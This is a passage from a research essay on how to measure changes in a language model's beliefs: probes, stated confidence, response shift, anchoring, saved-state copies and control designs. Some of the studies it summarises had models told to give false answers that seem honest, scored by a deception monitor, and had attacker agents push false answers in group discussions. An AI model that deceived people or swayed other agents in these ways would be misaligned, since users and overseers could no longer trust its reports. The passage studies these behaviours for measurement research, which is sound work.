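Smolin and Wilder treat a model's outputs as noisy readings of one belief. On that view, each channel's reading changes by its loading times the change in belief, plus error. If all the loadings are positive and the instruments stay the same, every channel should move in the same direction on average, and the sizes of these movements should stay in the same proportion from one event to the next.

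Tran argues that the signals cannot all estimate the same underlying confidence, because they respond to different interventions and give conflicting results for the same transcript. Stated confidence responds to the number of turns, likelihood to how fluently the model repeats itself, P(True) to contradiction, and the probe (in Qwen2.5-7B) to whether the model keeps its answer. If so, two papers that measure "confidence" with different signals report numbers that can't be compared.

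This argument against a single belief is too strong. We would also expect opposite movements if a second turn shifts the intercept of each instrument. For example, the likelihood of an answer can rise just because the model's earlier answer is now in the context. We can roughly check for this in Tran's data. The request to answer again adds a turn but no evidence, so we can subtract its effect from the effects of the two objections.

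| Change beyond that from asking again | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with a wrong answer | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| Objection with the right answer | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

All four signals now fall after the objection with a wrong answer, and none moves much after the objection with the right one, so most of the conflict in the original averages came from the extra turn. This is only weak evidence for a single belief, because only one objection moved the signals much, and a single-belief model with free loadings can fit any four changes from one objection. The result does show that opposite signs alone don't rule out a single belief.

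The changes in ranking are harder to reconcile with a single belief. A shifted intercept leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't explain why stated confidence became better at separating right from wrong answers while likelihood became worse. Changes in the loadings or the amount of noise might explain this, but if every event may change the intercepts, the loadings and the noise, almost no data could count against the single-belief hypothesis. Metric and scalar invariance would also have failed, so subtracting readings would not be justified.

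Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) for a model's internal representation, which leave open whether its outputs agree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people don't work on models. If someone bets a dollar on P rather than on Q, we can infer that they think P more likely, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal their beliefs. That was reasonable in 2024, but models now choose tools and carry out tasks, so there is much more behaviour to study.

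The game experiments show how a representation can meet some of these criteria better than others. The Sobotka probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs on four of the five hidden facts tested. To test whether a model used the represented belief, the researchers pushed its activations along the probe's direction and checked whether its play moved towards what it would do if the belief were true. In the repeated games, it did so in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model stayed near chance. The models also left much of their information unused, since playing the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own moves in about 95% of the repeated games.

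Weak steering could mean that the probe found a direction that predicts the hidden fact but isn't the one the model relies on. Comparing lost earnings avoids this problem because it involves no intervention. The models also underused the beliefs they stated. So these models had fairly accurate information that only weakly guided their play. Because the four criteria are matters of degree, we can call this a weak case of belief without deciding whether it counts as belief. If no representation met the criteria well, Herrmann and Levinstein think talk of a model's beliefs would probably not be useful.

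### Do stated beliefs explain decisions?

Yamin and colleagues tested something close to the "use" criterion without looking inside the model. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks. In one conversation the model stated the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. They then checked whether a near-rational agent who held the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. Their tests didn't require assuming how bad each kind of error is, and they allowed for some randomness in the choices.

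One test is whether the stated probability includes all the information about the patient that the decision reflects. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the stated probability includes all the information behind the diagnoses, the condition should be equally common among those 20 and the other 80. If 12 of the 20 have it but only 18 of the 80 do, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out.

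All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction varied widely between tasks. For DeepSeek, it was 22% on heart disease and about zero on diabetes.

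A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass that test, so there is a second one. As the stated probability rises, the decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient has the condition. The decisions clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the data were consistent with a shift but didn't establish a strict one. Llama's decisions about fever failed the test.

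The failures on the first test are compatible with a model having a single belief about each patient. Suppose its stated probability equals that belief plus some noise, and its decision depends on the belief itself. The decision would then contain information that the stated probability lacks, and the model would fail. The failures rule out only that the stated probability is identical to the belief. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to falsify a report than to proving that the model holds the belief, and a model capable enough to misreport its beliefs consistently could pass.

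Models that did well on the decision tests did not consistently give more coherent probabilities. If a model gives smokers a 20% risk and non-smokers a 10% risk, and estimates that half of the patients smoke, it should give a patient whose smoking status is unknown a 15% risk. The language models usually departed from this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did.

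On the present evidence, it is reasonable to treat a strong model's written outputs as approximately expressing a single belief. Strong models' stated probabilities nearly account for their decisions in most of these tasks, and Smolin and Wilder could predict one kind of answer from another. The approximation is poor for the mixture of statements, token probabilities and probes that Tran compared in small models. It is unknown whether it would work better for that mixture in frontier models, because researchers outside the companies can't read those models' activations.

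### What the views imply for the instrument artifact

In the rent-control example, the self-report fell by 6 points, the judge's score fell by 7, and the researcher who switched from one to the other reported a fall of 25. If both instruments measure the same belief, the 6 and 7 points both estimate the same change, and the remaining 18 or 19 points are measurement bias, which anchor items could in principle remove.

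If the instruments measure different quantities, as Tran argues, there is no single true change to check the 25 against. The model's stated agreement fell by 6 points and the conviction in its speeches fell by 7, and both figures can be right. The researcher could still use one reading to predict the other, just as height can be used to predict weight. But subtracting one reading from the other would make no sense, even after converting the scales, because stated agreement and conviction would still be different quantities.

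For Herrmann and Levinstein, what counts as an artifact depends on which internal representation best meets their criteria, and a researcher would have to check the criteria both before and after the event. Training might leave the representation of a claim unchanged but make the model rely on it more. A probe would then show no change, while the model's decisions changed considerably. The new decisions would not be an artifact, because the model has changed, though not in the strength of its belief. The facts that Slocum and colleagues put in system prompts may be an example of the opposite case, since a probe classified them as true but the model abandoned them when challenged.

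The decision tests suggest a more practical standard. The researcher could record which housing policies the model recommends at each level of stated agreement, both before and after the debate. Suppose its stated agreement is now 74, but it recommends what it used to recommend at 60. The debate changed either how the model uses the agreement scale or the goals behind its recommendations. Decisions about unrelated policies would help distinguish these explanations, because a change in how the model uses the scale should appear there too.

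## Is it enough to use the same instrument twice?

A researcher who asks for the same rating before and after the debate doesn't have to correct for a gap between channels. In the rent-control case, the self-report falls from 80 to 74, and those 6 points are a much better estimate of the change than the 25 that came from switching to a judge. But repeating the wording doesn't guarantee that the instrument stays the same. The first rating depends only on the question, while the second also depends on everything before it in the conversation, which may include ten rounds of argument, the first question and the first answer. Any of this can change how the model interprets the claim or uses the rating scale.

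### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager faced this problem in research on organisations. In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), they distinguished three kinds of change.

Alpha change is a real change on a scale that stays constant. If the debate persuades the model that rent control does less harm than it had thought, and 80 still means what it meant before, the fall to 74 is alpha change.

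In beta change, the respondent recalibrates the scale. Suppose the other debater reserves ratings above 75 for well-established facts, and the model starts doing the same. A belief that used to get 80 now gets 74, and the model's ratings of unrelated claims fall too.

Gamma change is a change in what the concept means to the respondent. Before the debate, the model might take "the supply of rental housing" to mean newly built flats, and afterwards all flats on the market, including those that landlords stop letting. The 74 and the 80 are then answers to different questions, so the 6-point difference doesn't measure an amount of change. GPT-5.6 Terra's switch from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" in Qian's debates is a likely example, because the model had changed how it read the question but had hardly changed its view.

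Questions about "confidence" are especially prone to gamma change. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models report separately how likely their answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. They told Qwen3-32B to give false answers that appeared honest. On one benchmark, the answers that a monitoring model flagged as deceptive averaged 0.07 for likelihood of being correct and 0.44 for defence. When the instructions also demanded maximum certainty, the average for defence rose to 0.85, while the average for likelihood of being correct stayed at about 0.05. A model that reports a single "confidence" could mean either. If it reports how likely its answer is to be correct before a debate and how firmly it can defend that answer afterwards, its reported confidence can rise without any change in belief.

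### Detecting response shift

Health researchers call beta and gamma changes response shift. A patient who gets used to nausea during chemotherapy may rate the same nausea lower at the end than at the start, which would make the treatment look easier to bear than it was. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain how to detect such shifts with a procedure that Oort introduced in 2005. The procedure uses the earlier linear model, with a separate loading and intercept for each occasion. The researcher tests whether these parameters are equal across occasions and lets them differ for any items that fail. The researcher then compares the latent means and counts any difference between them as true change.

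| Type of response shift | Sign in the fitted model | Possible example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | An intercept changes | The same belief gets a lower rating on one question |
| Reprioritisation | A loading becomes larger or smaller | Ratings of "rent control discourages building" start to follow the overall belief more closely |
| Reconceptualisation | A loading becomes zero, or stops being zero | A question about evictions starts to reflect the belief about supply |

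*Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* also counts a change in an item's error variance as a kind of recalibration. Verdam and colleagues ignore it because it doesn't affect the comparison of means. Recalibration corresponds to beta change, reconceptualisation to gamma change, and a change in the latent mean to alpha change. A changed loading could be beta or gamma change, because the respondent may have stretched the scale or the item may have become more relevant.

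Suppose the model rates several hundred housing claims, in four wordings each, before and after an event, and every wording has a loading of 60. The average rating falls by 6 points on three wordings and by 16 on the fourth. The simplest explanation is that the average belief fell by 0.1 and the fourth wording's intercept fell by 10. The plain average of the four falls is 8.5 points, which overstates the fall due to belief by 2.5 points. But if the event had lowered all four intercepts by 10, with the same change in belief, every wording would have fallen by 16. The procedure would then give a fall in belief of about 0.27 and no response shift, and only anchor items would reveal the shift.

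The procedure also assumes that the latent variable causes the readings. This is reasonable for four wordings of one claim, but less so for a "view of housing policy" that combines ratings of rent control, zoning and subsidies, because the overall view may be no more than the sum of the three. A debate that changed only the model's belief about zoning would change how the ratings relate to one another, and the procedure could wrongly classify that as response shift.

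### Asking about the earlier belief afterwards

The then-test, or retrospective pretest, is meant to measure recalibration directly. Howard and colleagues, who coined the term "response shift", promoted the test in the late 1970s. After the event, respondents rate their present state and then use the same question to rate their state before the event. Because they give both ratings at the same time, they should use the scale the same way for both.

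Suppose that after the debate the model rates its agreement at 74, and says that its earlier belief deserved a 90. The researcher would split the observed change as follows:

74 − 80 = (74 − 90) + (90 − 80) = −16 + 10 = −6.

On this reading, the belief fell by 16 points, but the model also began giving higher ratings for the same level of belief, which hid 10 points of the drop. The split is correct only if the 90 describes the model's belief before the debate.

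People often misremember their earlier state. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 24 cancer patients before and after radiotherapy. The patients thought aloud while answering seven questions about their health and quality of life. At the second interview, they answered each question for the past week and then for the week before the first interview. Only 60 of the 162 retrospective answers referred to the same period and described the patient's condition in the same way as the original answer. One man repeated the score he had just given for the present. A woman rated her earlier quality of life at 7 because she was comparing it with her current state, which she had rated at 3.

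The two ratings from the second interview often didn't share a frame of reference either. The researchers compared five parts of the reasoning behind each answer, such as the standard that patients judged themselves against. These differed in 401 of 701 comparisons between the two ratings from the second interview, and in 382 of 701 between the ordinary ratings before and after treatment. The sample is small, and thinking aloud may have changed the answers, but these results contradict both assumptions behind the then-test.

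*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried to adjust the then-test for recall bias in older hospital patients. However, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, says that no valid method separates recalibration from the other processes involved, including recall error. That study counted a difference as recalibration only if it was at least a tenth of the scale.

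It isn't clear that a language model has anything to recall. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) criticises a study in which Luo and colleagues had models secretly choose a concept and asked them at several points what they had chosen. Luo and colleagues treated the answers as readings of a hidden belief, so when the answers drifted, they concluded that the belief was changing. Shkolnikov argues that each answer shows only what the model favours after it has processed the question.

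To test this, Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and no run could contain its own choice. When asked later what they had chosen, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across the ten. Repeating the question produced the same sort of drift that Luo and colleagues had found. When the prompt instead told the model which option was its secret choice, that option got about 99.9% of the answer probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

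Unlike a secret number, a belief about rent control gives researchers an earlier state to measure, because the model's weights give it some tendency to rate the claim near 80 before anyone asks. Shkolnikov doesn't deny that models can have belief-like representations. But the critique applies to the then-test's 90, because the model produces that number after the debate. If the first rating is still in the conversation, the model can copy the 80, and the then-test will show no recalibration whether or not there was any. If the first rating isn't there, the model may have to infer its earlier belief, perhaps by assuming that a debater who made several concessions must have started out very sure. A researcher who saved the original conversation can return to it and ask again, so the model doesn't need to recall its earlier belief.

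*Don't Ask* tried something close to a then-test on eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of a conversation, the models rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were "right now", and separately how they had felt while writing their last response. The researchers compared both ratings with a probe's average score over that response. For interest, focus and impulsivity, an increase of one standard deviation in the probe score was associated with an increase of 0.03 standard deviations in the "right now" rating and 0.07 or 0.08 in the retrospective rating. For wellbeing, the association did not differ significantly between the two ratings. Asking about the past therefore recovered very little of what the probe had measured, at least for these states, which are not beliefs.

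### What the first reading does to the second

An earlier answer in the conversation can anchor later ones. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, a model named an option at random and, with that answer still in its context, favoured the same option in about 99% of continuations. This case is extreme because the model had no other basis for its answer and the task called for consistency. Anchoring may also explain why the probability of repeated answers rose to almost 1 in *The Cost of Reasoning*.

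Anchoring on an earlier answer makes a real change look smaller. If the model's rating was 80 before the debate and would be 60 afterward without anchoring, giving the earlier answer half the weight makes the second rating 70. The measured fall is then 10 points instead of 20. So if the model could see its first rating, a similar second rating is weak evidence that its belief stayed the same.

A repeated question can also have the opposite effect, because people often ask again when they doubt an answer. In Tran's dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell just as far when the user said the answer was correct as when the user simply asked again. Implied doubt could explain the drop after a repeated question but not the drop after confirmation, so any second turn seems to be enough to lower this model's stated confidence. Phi-4's confidence rose after the same replies, so there is no standard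 correction for having asked before.

Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation prevents one answer from affecting the next. *Don't Ask* did this for every rating. But each question still affects its own answer. The researchers read the probes at the first token of the model's reply, once after a rating question and once after the user's real next message. The typical difference between the two readings was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last response, which mentions no feelings, moved the scores just as far and, on average, in the same direction.

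Using the same question twice in a before-and-after comparison would cancel out a constant shift, but not a loss of information. The probe scores at the starts of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, compared with only 0.12 between an ordinary reply and the answer to a rating question. The scores also varied about a fifth as much after the rating question. Some of this is probably due to the format, since a model about to output a single digit has little room to express a mood.

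The effect may be smaller for confidence in an answer. *Don't Ask* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which removing a request for confidence from a multiple-choice prompt barely changed instruction-tuned models' answer probabilities. A rating of rent control could show either the larger effect or the smaller one.

### Re-scoring answers in a fresh context

Instructions that remain in the context can affect a self-report too. If a system prompt instructs a model to answer falsely and the model then reports that its answer is probably false, it may only be repeating the prompt. Asad and colleagues checked for this by showing the same model the original question and its final answer in a new conversation, without the system prompt, the reasoning or the earlier reports. The model again rated how likely the answer was to be correct.

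These are some of the average ratings for two of the models.

| Answers | Model | Original context | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, ethical choices | Qwen3-32B | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Told to lie, ethical choices | GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Told to lie, scenarios with pressure to deceive | Qwen3-32B | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Told to lie, scenarios with pressure to deceive | GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.11 | 0.27 |
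| Not told to lie, flagged as deceptive, same scenarios | Qwen3-32B | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Not told to lie, flagged as deceptive, same scenarios | GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Not told to lie, not flagged, same scenarios | Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Not told to lie, not flagged, same scenarios | GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The rows for models told to lie include only the answers that the monitor flagged. In the pressure scenarios, removing the instruction raised the rating by about 0.16 for both models, so part of the original report just repeated the instruction. Most of the gap between flagged and unflagged answers remained. On the ethical choices, Qwen's average of 0.05 is the lowest score the scale allows, so any small change there would go undetected.

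The echo was much stronger in some answers that the monitor did not flag, such as refusals and answers that the model openly presented as wrong. Qwen's average ratings for groups of these answers ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 in the original context and from 0.47 to 0.94 in a fresh one. The original context can also hide a difference between flagged and unflagged answers. In the pressure scenarios, GPT-OSS-20B rated the two about equally in the original context, at 0.78 and 0.76, but at 0.56 and 0.75 in a fresh one, though only 23 answers were flagged.

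The test rules out the simplest explanation, that the models gave low ratings only because the instruction was still present. It doesn't show what a model believed while writing, because the answer is still visible and any competent reader might give a low rating to a weak argument or an obvious falsehood in it. The result also depends on the channel. For GLM's flagged answers, the probability of "True" averaged between 0.57 and 0.89 in the fresh context, while the stated ratings averaged between 0.17 and 0.56.

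A fresh context would remove the effect of the rent-control debate, which changed the model only through the text in its context. Without that text, the model would again rate the claim at about 80, whatever the debate had done. Showing it the closing statement would not help, because the model would then be judging a speech. Fresh contexts are much more useful when training has changed the weights, because the researcher can ask the same question in an empty conversation before and after training. The trained model may still use the scale differently, but its earlier answers and instructions can't be the reason.

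### A probe re-tested after the first turn

Reading a probe doesn't require asking the model a question, so it avoids anchoring and echoes. The probe's sensitivity can still change during a conversation, and *Don't Ask* checked for this. At various turns, the researchers told the model to answer in, for example, the most interested or the most bored way possible, and regenerated its response. They removed the instruction from the context before reading the probe. Then they measured how far apart the two kinds of response scored, in standard deviations of the probe's scores on the original responses.

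| State | Separation at the first turn | Separation at later turns | Later as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.2 | 2.4 | 75% |
| Impulsivity | 2.5 | 1.9 | 76% |

The probes still clearly distinguished the two poles, so the paper reasonably treats them as valid throughout. But if the instruction affected the model equally at every turn, the probes' loadings fell by about a quarter. A real increase in interest that would raise the score by 1 standard deviation at the first turn would raise it by only 0.75 later. Repeated asking can't explain the drop, because the rating questions were never kept in the conversation.

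As with a frozen probe after training, a lower loading can also change the average score when the state hasn't changed. Responses that scored 2 standard deviations above the intercept would now score 1.5. This could explain part of the interest probe's fall of 0.51 standard deviations between the first and tenth turns. It doesn't explain the wellbeing results, because the separation there did not fall significantly. The wellbeing probe's score still fell by 0.63 standard deviations, while the models' own ratings rose by 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 9.

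The other possibility is that the instruction had less effect later in the conversation. After several ordinary turns, a model told to sound bored may sound less bored than it would have at the start. The responses would then differ less, and the probe's closer scores would be accurate. If a judge who didn't know which turn each response came from still found the later responses as different from each other as the early ones, a change in the loading would be the better explanation.

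## Which designs separate a changed belief from a changed instrument?

A researcher who saved a conversation can return a model to the moment before a debate and ask it a different question, which is impossible with a person. Similarly, a researcher who saved the weights from before a training run can question the model as it was before that run. To get the judge's missing score of 62, the rent-control researcher could have copied the conversation just before the debate, had the model write a statement in the copy, and given that statement to the judge. The debate would then have taken place in the original conversation, which didn't include the extra question.

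### Reading a saved state again

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such copies in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, the study that Shkolnikov criticised. After each turn, they put their question to a copy of the whole dialogue, which kept the questions out of the main conversation. Shkolnikov's objection concerns what the answers mean.

The researcher can also make the copy long after the event. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them argued for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the remaining agents for its answer. Because these answers never entered the chat, the researchers could later rebuild each agent's exact input from the logs, and they verified this on 8,840 of the private questions. They then asked the same agents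 new questions at the same points in the discussion.

With three attackers, 58.8% of the agents gave the false answer in the final round when asked to draw on their knowledge and the discussion, compared with 53.1% when asked for the answer they themselves believed. The agents' states were identical, so the 5.7-point difference comes from the wording. The second wording lowered the share by 15 points for Gemma 4 but raised it by half a point for Mistral Small.

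Saved states also let the researcher postpone the first reading until after the event. The researcher can then take all four readings of the rent-control table in one session, in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model or the judge would affect both the earlier and later states.

But the copy has to match the original. *Don't Ask* generated most of its conversations through an online service but measured local copies compressed to 4 bits, so the probes were applied to a slightly different model from the one that wrote the replies. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) checked a smaller difference. It put yes/no questions to copies of a conversation and read only the 20 most likely tokens, then re-scored 309 of these readings offline with the full vocabulary. The two sets correlated at 0.98–0.99. The check is less informative about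 intermediate values, because 83% of the readings in that study were close to one extreme or the other.

Each measurement needs its own copy of the conversation, because a model's earlier answer can shift its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then measured the log-odds of "yes" for a different question about chess. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 open-weight models tested. The shift could be towards the first answer or away from it, and in one Qwen3 model a new system prompt reversed its direction, so no fixed correction would remove the effect.

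This matters for anchor items. Suppose the researcher asks about rent control and then, in the same copy, about an anchor claim. A lower rating for rent control could drag the anchor down with it, and the researcher would mistake a real change of belief for a change in how the model uses the scale. (Armstrong's paired questions were always about the same thing, so the effect on a truly unrelated anchor may be smaller.)

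### Two formats at the same position

Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, compared two formats for asking about a belief at the same point in a game. The game was a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and the opponent wins by capturing whichever piece holds it. At each turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. One format let the model name a few likely pieces and give one combined probability for the rest. The other required a probability for every piece still on the board. Joshi could ask in both formats before the model moved because the belief question went out in a separate call and nothing from it carried over to later calls.

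In 334 positions from the early part of 24 games, the model gave a usable answer 90.4% of the time in the first format and 24.6% in the second, the full list. Joshi had decided beforehand to accept a drop of at most 15 percentage points for the full list. The 95% interval for the paired difference ran from −72 to −60 points. In nearly all the failures, the model named a piece that was no longer on the board or left out one that was.

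When Joshi supplied the list of pieces and had the model give a probability for each, the share of usable answers was 22 points higher than in the first format. But reordering the list changed the probabilities. The average distance between answers that differed only in list order was 0.18, meaning about 18% of the probability moved to other pieces. Joshi could calculate this for only 49 of 85 positions, because the other 36 lacked a full set of usable answers.

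Both formats were tested on the same position, so differences between positions can't explain these results. However, the tests only establish which format the model could answer reliably, not the gap between the beliefs elicited by the two formats, because Joshi's rules for these tests forbade looking at how accurate the probabilities were.

A second experiment shows why the pairing matters. Joshi ran 100 games with an old testing program and 100 with a rebuilt one, on the same day and under the same model name. The squared error of the stated probabilities was 0.053 higher than that of a uniform guess with the old program and 0.010 higher with the new one, a difference of 0.043 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.067). Changing the program therefore removed about four fifths of the model's apparent deficit.

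The cause of the 0.043 difference is hard to identify because six things changed together, including whether the model gave its move and its belief in one answer or two. The games also diverged, so the two programs asked about different positions, and each program excluded its own set of unusable answers. The difference is good evidence that a result can depend on the measurement program, but it doesn't estimate the gap between two instruments measuring the same belief.

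### Repeating one instrument, or all of them

The simplest design uses the same instrument at both times. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks the log-probability that a model gives to the true answer after every turn of Twenty Questions. Subtracting one turn from the next cancels a constant offset, but not a change in how the instrument works, including response shift. The method needs a known answer, which the rent-control claim lacks, though the researcher could track the probability of "True" instead.

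Reading every channel at both times, as Tran did with four signals, fills the whole table and lets the researcher check whether the channels moved by similar amounts instead of assuming they did. The full table still doesn't show which channel is right when they disagree, and it can't expose a shift that affects all of them, such as the general guardedness mentioned earlier.

Anchor items can expose some of those shifts. If the model's ratings of claims the debate should not affect fall by 2 points while its rating of rent control falls by 6, the best estimate of the change specific to rent control is 4 points. The anchors don't help if the model became more guarded only about housing. Anchors closer to rent control would detect that, but the debate is more likely to have changed the model's belief in them too.

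### Hiding the order from the judge

A judge can score the earlier and later texts on one scale, but knowing which text came later may bias the judge toward finding a change. In the challenge test of Sturgeon and colleagues, the judge saw the model's first answer, the objection and the second answer in order. That design suits a study of whether models defend their claims, but it is weaker as a measure of how far a belief moved because the judge never scores the two answers separately.

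For the rent-control claim, the judge should see each statement alone, in shuffled order, with no mention of a debate. A closing speech answers an opponent, unlike an opening statement, so the researcher should get comparable texts by making the same request in a copy of each state, perhaps for 150 words on the model's view of the claim. Phrases such as "as I conceded earlier" may still reveal which text came later. To check for this, the researcher can ask a second judge to guess the later of two statements. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding has worked.

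The private answers in the study by Huang, Zou and colleagues came close to this. One model labelled the answers from every round, with and without attackers. Its prompt contained the true statement, the false statement and the answer, but no round number. Some answers opened with "Based on the discussion", which revealed that they followed a discussion. A second judge relabelled 200 answers and agreed with the first on 87.5%. Applying the second judge's labelling rates to the full set lowers the final share of false answers with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. Without attackers the share was 0.6%, so disagreement of this size between judges can't account for much of the rise.

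Blinding doesn't remove a judge's bias against concessions, which will still lower the later score if the model concedes more after the debate.

### Asking again without the event

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured how many answers change merely because a question is asked twice. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and the study kept the 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its same first answer. One call included no information about its peers, one included their answers, and one included their answers and reasoning.

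| Second call | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| No information about peers | 37.0% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Without the control, a reader could attribute the whole 46.9% to the peers. The control suggests that seeing their answers added about 10 points.

The study itself measures conformity differently. It takes only the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer in the control call, and finds that the agent switched to a peer's answer in 29.3% of them after seeing one. Some of those switches could be chance, because an agent that kept its answer in one control call might have changed it in another. Running the control a second time would show how many of the 3,277 answers change with no peers involved.

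The wording of the control also matters. On a separate set of questions, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt asked the model to answer again and 16.7% changed when it asked the model to reconsider, so the control has to use the same request as the treatment. Some models are so unstable that subtracting the control's rate of change from the treatment's stops making sense. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers with no information about peers but only 48% when it saw their answers. The difference of −26 points would be an odd estimate of the peer effect, because the request to reflect alone was evidently a strong treatment itself.

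For a debate, the better control is neutral filler with the same number of turns and roughly the same length, like the filler that Qian used. The control can even rescue a mixed-instrument comparison. Suppose a copy of the pre-debate conversation reads filler, and the judge scores the model's next statement at 61. With the self-report of 80 as the first reading in both branches, the effect of the debate is

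(55 − 80) − (61 − 80) = 55 − 61 = −6.

Both branches began from the same state, so the self-report cancels, along with any offset it had. This leaves a comparison between two judge scores. The control can't remove a change of scale caused by the debate itself, because the filler branch had no debate.

### When the first question stays in the conversation

Sometimes the first measurement has to stay visible, for instance when the debate opens with each model stating its rating. That rating may change the effect of the debate. Richard Solomon's four-group design, from experimental psychology, tests for this by randomising the first measurement as well as the treatment, here the debate. One group gets both, one gets only the treatment, one gets only the first measurement, and one gets neither. All four get the final measurement.

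McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues reviewed ten such studies in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (2011). In one, Norwegian students trained to teach sex education to their peers, and the researchers asked six months later about condom use.

| | Trained | Not trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire beforehand | 70% | 51% | +19 |
| No questionnaire | 43% | 52% | −9 |

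An ordinary trial, in which everyone fills in the questionnaire, would have produced only the first row. The interaction is 19 − (−9) = 28 points. This estimate comes from small groups, the smallest with 49 people, and the interaction was weaker and not significant after a year. Across the ten studies, the review found sparse evidence of such interactions and concluded that the data were too poor to settle the question.

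In *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021) had participants read that 97% of medical scientists consider cannabis effective for chronic pain, that there is substantial evidence for it, or a neutral message. The 97% message was more persuasive than the substantial-evidence message, but only among people who had not answered the questions a week before. Those who had answered them rated cannabis as less effective the second time, whichever message they read. The study recruited the two groups separately, so some of the difference between them may reflect who took part.

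The usual analysis, due to Braver and Braver, starts by testing whether the treatment and the first measurement interact. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* uses this approach. It regresses the final reading on the treatment, the first measurement and their product, and combines the evidence from all four groups only if the product has no significant effect. In a small study, a non-significant product is weak grounds for combining the evidence.

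This design takes less effort and works better with language models. All four branches can start from one saved state, so the groups don't differ by chance at the start. The researcher can also take the first measurement on copies of the branches that skip it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this advantage in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They used logits to measure a model's confidence in its first answer, then gave it advice from a supposed second model, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it could not.

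A researcher who showed the model its first answer would therefore have found it far more stubborn. One branch, with the answer hidden and no advice, served as the re-asking control. (The hidden branch isn't quite a group without a first measurement, because the model could see that it had answered something.)

If every first reading takes place in a copy, the debate never contains it and the researcher doesn't need the Solomon design.

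### Opposite updates from one starting point

Jhang's design avoids the first reading by a different route. Each item comes with one sentence that should make a statement more likely and one that should make it less likely, and the model sees them in separate conversations. Let P₀ be the stated probability before either sentence, P₊ the probability after the strengthening one and P₋ the probability after the weakening one. Movement counts as positive when it goes in the expected direction, so the weakening change gets a minus sign, and the average is

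s = [(P₊ − P₀) − (P₋ − P₀)] / 2 = (P₊ − P₋) / 2.

P₀ drops out. It makes no difference which instrument produced it or how large that instrument's offset was. If one instrument produced both later readings, with intercept a and loading b, its own intercept drops out too:

s = [(a + b × belief₊) − (a + b × belief₋)] / 2 = b × (belief₊ − belief₋) / 2.

The earlier figures for gpt-4o-mini illustrate this. When the format changed from one estimate to five between the readings, a strengthening sentence seemed to move the model by +4.6 points and a weakening one by −21.9. Half the difference between these is about 13.2 points, the same movement found when both readings used five estimates. The mixed comparison therefore gave the right average effect, even though its figure for each sentence was badly wrong.

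The rent-control researcher could apply this idea by running two debates from the same saved state, one with an opponent who attacks the claim and one with an opponent who defends it. If the judge scores the closing statements at 55 and 67, s is 6 points. Any shift that both debates would cause, such as general caution, also cancels.

The design can't show whether the model responds more to attack than to defence, because that depends on

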